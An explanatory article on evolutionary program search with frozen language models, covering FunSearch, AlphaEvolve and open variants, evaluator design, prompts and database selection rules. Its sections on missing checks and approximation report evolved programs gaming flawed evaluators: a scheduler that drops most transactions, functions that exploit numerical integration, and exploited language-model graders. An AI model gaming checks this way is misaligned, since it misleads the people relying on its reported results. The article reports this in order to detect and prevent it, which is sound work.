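# Evolutionary program search with a frozen language model, and what it adds to the model alone

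## What the search is and where it came from

Evolutionary program search uses a language model to solve optimization problems. The model writes a computer program, an automatic test scores it, and the better programs go into the next prompt for the model to improve on. Google DeepMind built the first widely known system of this kind, FunSearch, in 2023, and its successor, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. An open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve followed six days after the announcement. Researchers have used these systems to find new mathematical constructions, and engineers have used them to speed up production code. The search does not change the language model's parameters.

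The search uses a language model to sample text. The model's weights, typically billions of numbers set by training, turn any prompt into a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Software draws one fragment according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the text is complete. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can produce a decent program one time and a program that crashes the next. A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed throughout the search. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used a frozen model in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the paper that introduced FunSearch, and did not train it further on the problems they gave it.

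Random draws are useful only if something sorts them. The evaluator is code that does this by running each candidate program, checking its output and returning one or more scores. Romera-Paredes and colleagues restrict the method to problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. On such problems, a wrong program wastes little more than some computing time, provided the evaluator has no flaw that lets the program score well.

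The remaining component is an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, picks good ones, varies them and keeps the variants for later rounds. Programmers have evolved programs this way for decades, a method called genetic programming, but they had to write the rules of variation by hand. The *AlphaEvolve* white paper (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) points out that such rules are hard to design and can miss what matters in a particular field. Here the language model replaces those rules. It was trained on a great deal of code, so its edits are far from random. A program database holds the population of scored programs and supplies the examples for the next prompt.

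### Twenty-six circles in a square

One small task can illustrate all of this. Place 26 circles, of whatever sizes, in a square with sides of length 1, so that none overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. In the notation of *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026), circle i has its centre at (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a radius rᵢ > 0, and a packing is valid if

rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ, for every circle i;

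(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)², for every pair i < j.

The first line keeps each circle inside the square. The second keeps the centres of any two circles at least as far apart as the sum of their radii. The score is r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆. A solution consists of 78 numbers. Checking a solution means testing 325 pairs of circles and 104 distances to the walls, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

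The best known score was 2.634 before AlphaEvolve, and Novikov and colleagues report raising it to 2.635. By August 2026 the record listed in Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square* was 2.635983. The old and new records differ by less than a tenth of one percent, and the reference list used before 2026 gave only three decimals, so even the starting point is slightly imprecise. The task is useful for explaining the method but much less useful for comparing systems, because a lead of a few ten-thousandths is weak evidence of which one searches better.

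### One turn of the loop

The developer Asankhaya Sharma published the open-source imitation, OpenEvolve, in May 2025 and used the 26 circles as his first example. According to the announcement, *OpenEvolve* (2025), the run began with a crude program that scored about 1.87 by putting one circle in the middle of the square and two rings of circles around it.

1. The harness (all the code around a model that prompts it, runs its output and feeds results back) draws a parent program from the database. On the first turn that can only be the ring program. Later the draw favours high scores without always taking the top one, and it brings along a few other programs as inspiration.

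2. It builds the prompt. This contains general instructions, the other programs with their scores, the parent with its score, and a request for an improvement. The instructions can hold a good deal of help. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) reprints OpenEvolve's message for this task, which casts the model as an expert in packing problems, tells it that AlphaEvolve reached 2.635, and mentions that dense packings tend towards hexagonal patterns while the edges of a square disturb them.

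3. The frozen model answers with a change. In AlphaEvolve the usual format is a passage to find in the parent and a passage to put in its place, with as many such pairs as the change needs. For short programs the model can write out the whole code again.

4. The harness applies the change, and the evaluator runs the resulting child program. Out come 26 centres and 26 radii.

5. The evaluator checks the two conditions and adds up the radii. Ten generations into Sharma's run, for example, the program had a central circle of radius 0.1675 and six neighbours of radius 0.1035 at a distance of 0.2715. The radii add up to 0.2710, so each neighbour clears the centre by 0.0005 and passes.

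6. The child goes into the database with its score, and the next turn begins. FunSearch throws away programs that crash, run too long or return something invalid.

A little notation makes it plain where change can enter. Write θ for the model's weights and Dₜ for the database after t turns. The harness builds a prompt x from Dₜ, the model draws a program c with probability p(c | x, θ), the evaluator computes the score s(c), and Dₜ₊₁ is Dₜ with the pair (c, s(c)) added. The database carries a t and the weights do not. Whatever one turn passes on to the next, it passes on through the prompt. (AlphaEvolve can also evolve the wording of its own instructions, which it keeps in a second database. That too reaches the model only as text.)

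In Sharma's run, the score rose to about 2.18 by generation 10 and about 2.32 by generation 100, by which time the program had switched to staggered rows. The final program scored 2.634. It hands the whole problem to SLSQP, a standard routine for numerical optimization with constraints. *OpenEvolve* gives the system too much credit when it presents this last step as the system's own discovery. When progress stalled, Sharma began a second phase with a larger population and a new system prompt that suggested optimization techniques. The reprinted message, which fits the first phase, had asked for an explicit arrangement rather than an iterative search. A person therefore removed a restriction and gave a hint shortly before the biggest late jump. With one run and no comparison, nobody can tell how much of the jump to credit to the loop.

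### Why the search is over programs

The model could also write the 78 numbers directly, but the record packing suggests why this is a poor plan. According to Packomania, it has 78 contacts, where a circle touches another circle or a wall. Each contact turns one of the inequalities above into an equation, so there are as many equations as unknowns, and an error in one decimal place will usually cause an overlap or waste some room. A numerical solver handles this routinely. In a program, the model can specify the method, such as starting from staggered rows and then calling the solver, and the processor computes the digits. At generation 100 of Sharma's run, the program was still little more than a list of typed coordinates, and its score was 0.3 below the final one.

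Romera-Paredes and colleagues had further reasons to search for programs. A program is often far shorter than the object it builds. For example, one of their results is a set of 512 vectors with eight entries each, and a short function generates all 4,096 numbers. A program can also work on larger cases of the same problem, and people can read it. When the researchers read one such function, they noticed a symmetry that helped them reach a stronger result.

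The user chooses how much the program should do. Novikov and colleagues describe several levels: evolve the raw solution as text, evolve a function that constructs it from scratch, evolve an algorithm that searches for it within a fixed time, or evolve solutions and search algorithms together. They suspect that constructors suit problems with highly symmetric solutions, because the code stays concise, and that search algorithms suit the rest. The results for packing 26 circles fit this guess, at least near the top of the table, where a packing with no axis of symmetry beat a July 2025 record (2.635977) that has one.

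When a program is allowed to call a solver, its score depends on the solver as well as the model, so a weak idea combined with a strong solver can look like a strong idea.

### From FunSearch to a cloud service

In 2022, before FunSearch, Lehman and colleagues had used a language model inside an evolutionary algorithm to evolve control programs for simulated robots. FunSearch added new results on established open problems, chiefly in combinatorics. Its users wrote a fixed program skeleton, and the search evolved only one function within it. For example, the skeleton might add elements to a set one at a time, while the evolved function decided which element came next. The model was Codey, a code model from Google's PaLM 2 family. Each prompt normally included two earlier programs, and the published results took on the order of a million samples.

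Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of May 14, 2025, presented a system that evolves entire codebases with a mixture of Gemini models, a fast one for volume and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions. The white paper sets the two systems side by side:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
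| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to evaluate a program | at most 20 minutes on one CPU | hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
| Samples from the model | millions | thousands suffice |
| Language models | small; no benefit from larger ones | frontier models; benefits from their strength |
| Context in the prompt | earlier solutions only | rich context and feedback |
| Scores to optimize | one | several at once |

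This table is the developers' own comparison of their old product with their new one, and its sample counts alone don't measure how much compute a search used. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, but Novikov and colleagues also say that AlphaEvolve can use on the order of 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single program. At that rate, a few thousand programs would take several hundred thousand hours. A million FunSearch programs at the full 20 minutes each would take about 330,000. These are high-end estimates for different hardware, and most tasks need far less.

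The open versions brought the method to people outside Google. ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, followed OpenEvolve. It rejects programs too similar to those it already holds and learns during the run which of several language models to use. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2026), in *ShinkaEvolve*, report a score of 2.63598 on the 26 circles after only about 150 proposed programs. CodeEvolve and GigaEvo are two other open systems of this type.

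Google meanwhile turned AlphaEvolve into a product, opening a private preview in December 2025 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*) and making it generally available on Google Cloud on July 9, 2026. According to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), the customer supplies an evaluator and a seed program marked to show which parts can be changed. Google supplies the language models, the program database and the code that assembles prompts. This division is a fair guide to which parts of the method are general and which someone has to build for each problem.

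### What is left to explain

The model's weights never change during the search, so the improvement must have another source. The most obvious candidate is the database, which lets the model build on its own best work. Some of the gain may also come from drawing thousands of programs and keeping the best, which can be done without a database by sending the same prompt thousands of times (independent sampling). The solver that the programs call may contribute too, as may hints in the prompt and the seed program. A final score doesn't separate these effects.

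Running the same frozen model without the stored programs separates the model's contribution from the search's. This comparison can allow the model one answer or as many as the search used. Novikov and colleagues tried a version of AlphaEvolve that shows the model the same initial program every time, and it did worse than the full system on both problems they tested. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) compared repeated prompting with twelve simple harnesses on five tasks, giving each method the same number of tokens. Repeated prompting beat some harnesses and lost to others, and on the 26-circle task it beat most of them.

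## Setting the task and scoring programs

Before the loop can run, someone has to write the evaluator, the marked starting program and any background for the prompt. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and spent, on average, no more than a few hours preparing each. This preparation can affect the result more than the choice of search method does. A mistake in the evaluator can produce a score that looks like a discovery.

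### What the user supplies

The evaluator is usually a Python function named `evaluate`. By convention, higher scores are better. For the 26 circles, the function needs little more than a dozen lines. In other tasks, it may train a neural network or run a search algorithm for several minutes.

The starting program has to run, but Novikov and colleagues allow it to be very crude, such as a few one-line functions that return constants. Two comment lines, `EVOLVE-BLOCK-START` and `EVOLVE-BLOCK-END`, enclose the code that the model may rewrite, and a file can hold several such blocks. The code outside them is a fixed skeleton that calls the evolved parts. In the white paper's example, a file for training an image classifier, the network design is inside a block and `evaluate` is outside, so the model can't edit the evaluator to give its programs whatever score it likes.

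The prompt can include equations, code snippets, written advice and whole research papers. The user can also write several versions of a passage and have the harness pick one at random each time, so that the prompts vary.

A useful score separates near misses from hopeless attempts. Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders in which every cylinder touches every other. They used a score based on the distances between cylinders, which changes with every small movement, whereas the number of contacts usually stays the same. They report that this made the search faster and more successful. Novikov and colleagues often got better results on the one measure they cared about when they optimized several. They guess that programs that do well on different measures are built differently, and so give the model more varied examples. For qualities that are hard to put in a formula,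 such as simplicity, a second language model can assign the score.

### What to evolve

The choice between evolving a solution, a constructor and a search algorithm mainly affects how much one call to the model achieves. A call takes far longer than testing one more arrangement of circles, and if each program builds a single object, each call yields a single candidate. Georgiev and colleagues worked this way on the first problem of their project, and the calls were the bottleneck. They then switched to what they call search mode, in which the evolved program is a search algorithm with a time limit of, say, 100 seconds. Its score is the score of the best object it finds, so one slow call can lead to millions of quick trials on an ordinary processor. They report much better results this way than from asking for the construction directly, but they give no controlled comparison.

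In search mode, each new heuristic usually starts from the best object that earlier heuristics found and tries to improve it. Early in a run, this favours programs that make large gains from a poor start, and later it favours programs that refine a good one. Novikov and colleagues call this succession of heuristics crucial to their records in mathematics. However, a program's score then depends partly on what earlier programs found, and the last program may do badly when it starts from nothing. Anyone can check the final object, but the final program may not be able to reproduce it.

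Constructors suit people who want to understand a result or extend it to other sizes. Georgiev and colleagues describe a generalizer mode, in which the program takes a size n as input and the evaluator averages its scores over many values of n. One of their tests was an old puzzle about how far a stack of n blocks can extend past the edge of a table. The answer is ½(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) block widths. Although the prompt hid most of the context, the system wrote a program for the general solution after one or two iterations. The result is well known, so the model may have recognized it. They also found that programs generalized better when the prompt showed earlier solutions only for small n.

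In some tasks, the heuristic needs its own score. To find faster ways of multiplying matrices, Novikov and colleagues evolved an optimization algorithm and ran each version from many random starting points. For each matrix size, they recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and the share of starts that reached that number. The number of multiplications is a whole number and seldom changes, but the share can rise long before it falls, so the search can still select better versions in the meantime.

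### Evaluating in stages

Fully evaluating every proposed program wastes time on the bad ones. An evaluation cascade avoids this by ordering the tests from easiest to hardest. AlphaEvolve first runs each new program on a small scale to catch faulty code, and a program reaches each later stage only if it did well enough in all the earlier ones. Suppose a quick test takes one minute, the full test takes sixty, and one program in five passes the quick test. Testing a hundred programs then takes 100 + 20 × 60 = 1,300 minutes, compared with 6,000 without the quick test.

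Screening programs on easy cases first is useful only if their performance there predicts their performance on hard ones. A program that is slow on small inputs but excellent on large ones would fail the first stage, and the search would discard it without testing it on the large ones.

### How much the formulation decides

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, measured the effect of the formulation on a problem called the uncertainty inequality. It concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, a second function that describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. If f is symmetric about zero, and neither f nor f̂ is positive at zero, then A(f) and A(f̂) cannot both be very small. The problem is to find the largest constant C for which

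A(f) · A(f̂) ≥ C for every such f.

Each function f gives an upper bound on C, equal to the product A(f) · A(f̂), so the goal of the search is to find a function with a small product.

No computer can search all functions, so somebody has to choose a family. The one that AlphaEvolve inherited from a 2017 mathematics paper is

f(x) = [α₀H₀(z) + α₁H₄(z) + α₂H₈(z) + α₃H₁₂(z)] · e^(−πx²), where z = √(2π) · x.

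The H's are Hermite polynomials, and using these four makes each f its own Fourier transform. Requiring f(0) = 0 leaves three coefficients to find. The 2017 paper got 0.3523 from this family. AlphaEvolve lowered this to 0.3521, as did every method that Gideoni and colleagues tried.

They then allowed eight polynomials instead of four, and rescaled them because the usual versions become numerically unstable at high degrees. With the same budget of $20, ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler sampling methods all reached 0.3482. Changing the formulation improved the result by 0.0039, about twenty times the improvement from searching within the old one.

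Even so, 0.3482 is not a record. Georgiev and colleagues list a published bound of 0.32831 and an announced but unpublished one of 0.3102. They also gave AlphaEvolve a third formulation, which uses a different set of polynomials, called Laguerre polynomials. In this formulation, the program chooses points where the curve touches zero without crossing it. AlphaEvolve matched 0.32831 with six such points and reached 0.321591 with twelve. It had stopped at 0.3521 when asked for three Hermite coefficients.

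This example favours the argument because almost any optimizer can find three numbers, so a tie between methods is unsurprising. Gideoni and colleagues checked three more problems by shrinking the search space. For instance, when they capped the radius of the circles at 0.1, all three methods reached 2.514. But shrinking a search space can never improve its optimum, so these checks give little evidence of how much a wider space would help elsewhere. For the uncertainty inequality, there is strong evidence that a better formulation helps more than a better search, but there is little such evidence for other problems.

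### What the prompt decides

The prompt can matter as much. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the 26 circles includes the best known score, advice to put larger circles in the centre and smaller ones towards the edges, a suggestion to use the corners, and the name of the solver SLSQP. Gideoni and colleagues ran the system three times with this prompt and three times with one that only states the task and its rules, keeping the starting program and all other settings the same. ShinkaEvolve found its published packing of 2.63598 in all three runs with the hints and in one of the three without them.

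With only six runs, two failures would both fall in the group without hints one time in five even if the hints had no effect. Larger effects in the mathematical experiments make the result more believable. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for every d, the running total of the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on stays between −2 and 2. Without advice, the system reached a length of about 200 before progress slowed. With the advice to try sequences that are multiplicative or nearly so (the term at position m × n equals the product of the terms at m and n), it reached 380 in the same time. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms.

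In another experiment, the hint gave a target but no method. The task was to find small Nikodym sets in a finite grid of q² points. A set is Nikodym if every point of the grid has a line through it whose other points all lie in the set. AlphaEvolve at first found sets roughly q log q points smaller than the whole grid. Georgiev and colleagues then reran it with the hint that a saving of about q^(3/2) points was possible, which is far more when q is large. The system immediately found sets with a saving of that order, and later matched the known size. Perhaps the number helped the model recall a construction from the literature.

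A prompt that helps one system can hurt another. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt to their two simple methods, their scores fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and from 2.6359 to 2.621. They suspect that whoever wrote the prompt had watched ShinkaEvolve's mistakes and added instructions to prevent them. Adding a ready-made function to the prompt worked better. The function finds the best radii once the centres of the circles are fixed, which is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly. With this function, repeated sampling reached ShinkaEvolve's packing within 1,000 attempts.

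Gideoni and colleagues point out that many published comparisons between search systems give each system its own prompt. If the formulation, starting program or hints differ, a gap in scores may have nothing to do with the search.

### A missing check

The transaction-scheduling task shows how an evaluator can reward the wrong thing. A program receives 100 database transactions and must order them so that they finish quickly. The score is

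10⁶ / (1 + makespan),

where the makespan is the time until the last transaction finishes. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three open search strategies on it, forty times each, with the same model and the same evaluator. The best programs were these:

| Strategy | Best score | Makespan | Transactions scheduled, out of 300 in three workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 |
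| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 |

AdaEvolve's program schedules one transaction from each workload and ignores the other 99. The evaluator checks that the returned list is a proper ordering of the transactions in it, but not that it includes all 100. A single transaction finishes quickly, so the makespan is very short and the score is more than four times any earlier result.

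A jump that large is suspicious. The flaw in OpenEvolve's program is harder to notice, because the program completes two workloads and drops about 45 transactions from the third. Its score is 13% higher than EvoX's, which would look like an ordinary improvement in a results table. Only the lowest-scoring of the three winning programs does the task.

The loophole also affects averages. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766 per run, against 4,255 for EvoX, but two of its forty runs scheduled one transaction per workload. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged roughly 3,900, and AdaEvolve's lead came entirely from the loophole. Oved and colleagues explain the flaw and kept these programs in their tables to stay comparable with earlier work. They also argue that many runs are useful for finding such flaws, since a study with three runs would have had only about a 15% chance of encountering this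 one. This benefit depends on somebody inspecting the winning program, because more runs also make it more likely that a program exploiting the flaw comes out on top.

### Approximation and tolerance

Other loopholes come from numerical approximation. In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, the goal was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which samples a function at only a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the integration routine and got an impossibly high score. Mathematicians had already proved an upper bound for this problem. An evaluator can use such a bound to flag impossible scores, but many open problems have no bound that is close enough to help.

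Georgiev and colleagues had the same problem elsewhere. An evaluator that checks whether a function is positive at a grid of points will miss a dip below zero between two of them, and cheap language models used as part of an evaluator were unreliable enough to be exploited. For the overlap problem, they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. This narrows the search space, whereas widening it helped with the uncertainty inequality. A wider space can contain better solutions, but also more ways to exploit an approximate evaluator's errors.

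Circle packing has a milder form of the problem. A solver that works with rounded numbers may leave two touching circles overlapping by a trillionth, so it is tempting to let the evaluator accept any overlap up to some tolerance ε. The rule for each pair of circles then becomes

distance between the centres ≥ rᵢ + rⱼ − ε.

If the evaluator allows circles to overlap by up to ε and allows the same slack at the walls, a valid packing still passes after ε/2 is added to every radius. This raises the score by 26 × ε/2 = 13ε without improving the packing.

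| Tolerance ε | Score gained by enlarging every circle |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000013 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000013 |
| 0 | none |

These small amounts matter because the July 2025 record of 2.635977 and the later one of 2.635983 differ by only 0.000006. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, though not with 10⁻⁷, the older packing could beat the newer one's score under the strict rule. Scores from evaluators with different tolerances are therefore not comparable in the sixth decimal place, or even in the fifth if one evaluator allows 10⁻⁶.

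Gideoni and colleagues use the check from AlphaEvolve's validation script, which has no tolerance, so a program that relies on a solver may have to shrink its circles slightly to pass. When comparing methods, they count two results as equal if a standard numerical routine treats them as close, which for this task means they differ by less than about 0.000026. This margin covers the gain from either tolerance.

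To match the three decimals of the reference list, the researchers deliberately cut off the later digits of AlphaEvolve's packing before publishing it, and claimed only the improvement in the third decimal. Others soon refined the published packing, and Georgiev and colleagues then beat their results with a short new experiment. They say that further gains on this problem depend largely on how much computing someone is willing to use.

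### Choosing the luckiest program

Some evaluators give the same program a different score each time. Gideoni and colleagues studied this on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students with 30 questions in each yearly set they used. The programs being evolved were small harnesses that could each call the model GPT-4.1 nano up to ten times per question, for example to generate several solutions and then a critique of each. A harness's score was the share of correct answers over three passes through the 2024 questions, 90 answers in all.

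ShinkaEvolve, an older system called ADAS, and simple repeated sampling each searched for a good harness this way. When each method's best harness was tested on the 2025 questions, its accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. The comparison was majority voting, which needs no search and takes the model's most common answer after asking it the same question five or ten times. Majority voting's accuracy fell by only about five points, and on the 2025 questions it beat every harness the searches had found.

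Selection on noisy scores explains much of this. Suppose fifty harnesses are equally good, with true accuracy μ, and each measured score has a standard deviation of σ. The best of the fifty scores will then average about

μ + 2.25σ,

although nothing distinguishes the winner but luck. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that about 60 passes through the questions would bring σ down to 0.5 points. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of passes, so three passes imply a σ of roughly 2.2 points. The luckiest of fifty equal harnesses would therefore look about five points better than it is. Add the five points that majority voting lost, perhaps because the 2025 questions were harder, and the total is close to the drop that they observed. This is only a rough estimate, since they measured the noise on majority voting and other harnesses may be noisier or steadier.

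### Checks that catch a misleading score

Exact verification catches approximation errors. For the uncertainty inequality, Georgiev and colleagues had a fast evaluator that used rounded arithmetic and could be exploited, and a slow one that used exact fractions. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues round every entry of a proposed algorithm to the nearest whole or half number before scoring it, so that they score an exact algorithm with no hidden rounding error. They also tell the model to aim for whole or half numbers.

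A proof can sometimes show that an exact solution exists near an approximate one. In a search for spheres that all touch a central sphere, the evaluator added up the remaining overlaps. Once the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, a short mathematical argument showed that an exact arrangement exists close by. In a problem about spreading points evenly over a sphere, by contrast, Georgiev and colleagues accepted any arrangement with an error below 10⁻⁸. Some of these beat the published tables, but they are high-precision candidates, and the authors leave certification to future work.

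Repeating an evaluation reduces the effect of luck, and a cascade makes the repetition less expensive. Gideoni and colleagues suggest giving every harness a short test, then repeating the evaluation many more times for the best fifth. They estimate that this costs half as much as giving every harness a long test. For final results, they recommend confidence intervals and at least 300 answers, or ten passes through a 30-question exam.

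They also warn against ranking by averages alone. A harness that scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time averages 20.8%, yet it usually loses to one that always scores 20%. They instead use the probability of dominance, the chance that one run of a harness beats one run of each of its rivals. With this measure and a cascade, repeated sampling found a harness that beat all the earlier ones on the 2025 questions. It did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, a simple method that requires no search.

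Finding out whether a harness works only on the 2024 questions requires testing it on new ones, not running it on the same questions again. The 2025 exam was suitable because GPT-4.1 nano's training data ended in June 2024, so the model could not have seen the exam's questions.

None of these checks would have caught the transaction scheduler, because the same flawed evaluator would have accepted the program on both old and new workloads. Somebody had to look at the program's output and notice that 99 of the 100 transactions were missing. A test for missing transactions is easy to add once somebody knows it is needed.

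Reading the program can also correct a wrong conclusion drawn from a correct score. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for sets of N numbers, in arithmetic modulo a large prime, that produce few distinct sums and few distinct products. The known constructions give about N^(3/2), and for primes around a billion AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. With help from Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, they worked out how the program built its sets. The method resembled a construction from older work on whole numbers, and the small advantage came from features that matter only at moderate sizes. They concluded that the advantage would be negligible for very large N, so the sets were not evidence of a better general bound.

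## Storing, choosing and rewriting programs

The search needs a rule for how often to show each scored program to the model again. Always showing the best program makes every new one a variation on the same idea, and progress stops when that idea can't be improved further. But if programs are chosen without regard to score, most model calls are used on poor ones. FunSearch's rule is the easiest to study because Romera-Paredes and colleagues published pseudocode and a full list of settings. Google DeepMind has said much less about AlphaEvolve's database, so the people who built open versions had to make their own choices.

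### Islands and clusters

FunSearch divides its database into ten islands, each of which begins with a copy of the user's starting program. To build a prompt, the database picks an island at random and draws two programs from it. Whatever the model writes goes back to the same island. The islands develop separately, so a poor idea that spreads through one doesn't affect the other nine.

Every four hours, the database empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each one with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues want this to end searches that are stuck and give promising ones more time. Each of the five emptied islands chooses among five survivors, so the chance that the best program overall spreads to at least one of them is 1 − (4/5)⁵, or about 67%.

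Within an island, the database groups programs with the same signature into a cluster. A program's signature is the list of its scores on the separate test inputs. With two inputs, for example, a program that scores 10 and 20 has the same average as one that scores 20 and 10, but they go into different clusters because they do well on different inputs. A cluster of a hundred programs that all score 10 and 20 is no more likely to be drawn than if it held only one, which stops near-copies from crowding out other programs.

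The database picks a cluster first and then a program inside it. If cluster i has the overall score sᵢ, such as the average over its inputs, the probability of picking it is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T), with T = T₀ · (1 − (n mod N) / N).

This is a softmax, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities. The temperature T sets how strongly it favours high scores. T₀ is 0.1, N is 30,000, and n is the number of programs stored on the island since it last restarted. The temperature therefore falls steadily from 0.1 towards zero, then jumps back to 0.1 at every 30,000th program. (The language model has a sampling temperature of its own, which stays at 1.)

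An island might have three clusters that score 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Only the differences between scores matter, so the best cluster can be given a weight of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the cluster that scores 0.9 then has a weight of e⁻¹ and the one that scores 0.8 has a weight of e⁻². At 0.05, which the island reaches after 15,000 programs, those weights fall to e⁻² and e⁻⁴.

| Cluster's score | Weight at T = 0.1 | Probability | Weight at T = 0.05 | Probability |
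|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.135 | 9% | 0.018 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 24% | 0.135 | 12% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 67% | 1 | 87% |

Each prompt needs two programs, and the pseudocode doesn't specify whether both can come from the same cluster. If they can, both come from the same cluster in 51% of prompts at the higher temperature and 77% at the lower one. The weakest cluster appears in 17% of prompts at first and only 3% later. An island's prompts thus start with varied examples, gradually draw more on its best programs, and become more varied again when the temperature jumps back up.

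These percentages depend on the units of the score. In the search that produced the set of 512 vectors, the score is the size of the set. If the program runs on only one test case, one extra vector multiplies a cluster's weight by e¹⁰, about 22,000, even at the highest temperature, 0.1. The database then takes nearly every example from the top cluster, so variety must come from the islands and the model's random draws. For the 26 circles, however, packings that score 2.630 and 2.635 would have almost equal chances at the same temperature. Anyone who reuses FunSearch's formula on a new task needs to rescale the scores or change the temperature.

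The four-hour reset interval raises a similar problem, because it is the same however fast the hardware is. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that 15 copies of StarCoder, an open code model, would take two days to write two million programs. That is about 17,000 programs per island between resets. If all of them were valid, the temperature of a newly restarted island would fall to about 0.044 before the next reset. On a machine a hundred times slower, the island would store only about 170 programs between resets, and its temperature would hardly change.

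### Short programs, and some errors in the recipe

Within a cluster, FunSearch is supposed to prefer shorter programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe this preference helps the search handle very large problems.

The published formula does the reverse. It defines ℓᵢ as minus the length of program i in characters and gives the program a weight of

exp[(ℓᵢ − min ℓ) / (max ℓ + 10⁻⁶)].

Every ℓ is negative, so the denominator is negative too. With two programs of 200 and 400 characters, the exponents are about −1 and 0, and the longer program wins 73% of the time. A version that matches the description in words would use the ordinary length L and a weight of

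exp[−(Lᵢ − L_min) / L_max].

The shorter program is then chosen 62% of the time. The preference is mild because the exponents always differ by less than 1, so the shortest program is never more than 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the longest.

Two other details of the pseudocode could cause problems for someone who copies it. It never saves the time of the latest reset, so after the first four hours a literal copy would empty five islands every time a new program arrived. It also stores programs that fail on some inputs, with scores for the inputs that worked. If the overall score is an average, a program can score higher by failing on an input where it would have done badly. For example, a program that scores 9 on a small case and 512 on a large one averages 260.5, but it would average 512 if it crashed on the small case.

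The remaining settings are easy to copy. The limits on time and memory are for the 512-vector task, and other tasks used higher ones.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Islands | 10 |
| Time between resets | 4 hours |
| Earlier programs in each prompt | 2 |
| Answers drawn from each prompt | 4 |
| Processes that call the model | 15 |
| Processes that evaluate programs | 140 |
| Limits for one program | 30 seconds, 2 GB of memory |

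### A grid that keeps different programs

Islands preserve variety by keeping populations apart, but two islands can still contain the same ideas. MAP-Elites requires the programs it stores to differ. The user chooses a few features of a program and divides the range of each into intervals to form a grid. Each cell keeps only the best program whose features fall within its intervals.

Suppose the features for the 26 circles are the length of the program and how it uses a numerical solver. After a while, the grid might look like this:

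| | No solver | One call to a solver | Solver with many starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 lines | 2.32 | 2.60 | empty |
| 60 lines or more | 2.41 | 2.59 | 2.634 |

A new short program without a solver scores 2.36. It replaces the program in its cell, which scored 2.32, even though four other programs score higher. A long program that calls the solver once scores 2.58, but the archive discards it because its cell already holds a program that scored 2.59. In an ordinary ranking, the second program would have placed above the first. A short program that tries many starting points would be stored with any valid score, because its cell is empty.

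The system can then choose examples from the filled cells with equal probability, 20% for each of the five programs, or favour the better ones. Choosing with equal probability often gives the model an approach that is weak now but may improve.

The choice of features determines what kind of variety survives. A grid based on the number of comments would preserve programs that do the same thing but have different numbers of comments. The number of cells also grows quickly as features are added. Three features with ten intervals each make 1,000 cells, and a run of 100 programs would leave at least 900 of them empty. With so few programs competing for the same cell, the archive would keep almost all of them. One remedy is to fix the number of cells in advance and divide the space into irregular regions around chosen centres. CodeEvolve, the open system introduced by Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues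 (2025) in *CODEEVOLVE*, offers both kinds of grid and keeps a separate one for each island.

Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's database uses an algorithm inspired by both MAP-Elites and island models, and that it is meant to bring back earlier ideas while balancing improvement against variety. Their description of the method doesn't specify the grid's features, the number of islands or the rule for choosing a parent program, so an outsider can build a similar system but can't check whether it works the same way.

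### Asking the model for a change

FunSearch's prompt looks like an unfinished file of code. The database sorts the two chosen programs by score and renames the weaker function `priority_v0` and the stronger one `priority_v1`. It then adds the first line of `priority_v2` below them and leaves the body for the model to write. The prompt shows which function is better but contains no scores. Before storing the new program, FunSearch checks whether it calls one of the earlier versions and rejects it if so, because the new function has to work without them.

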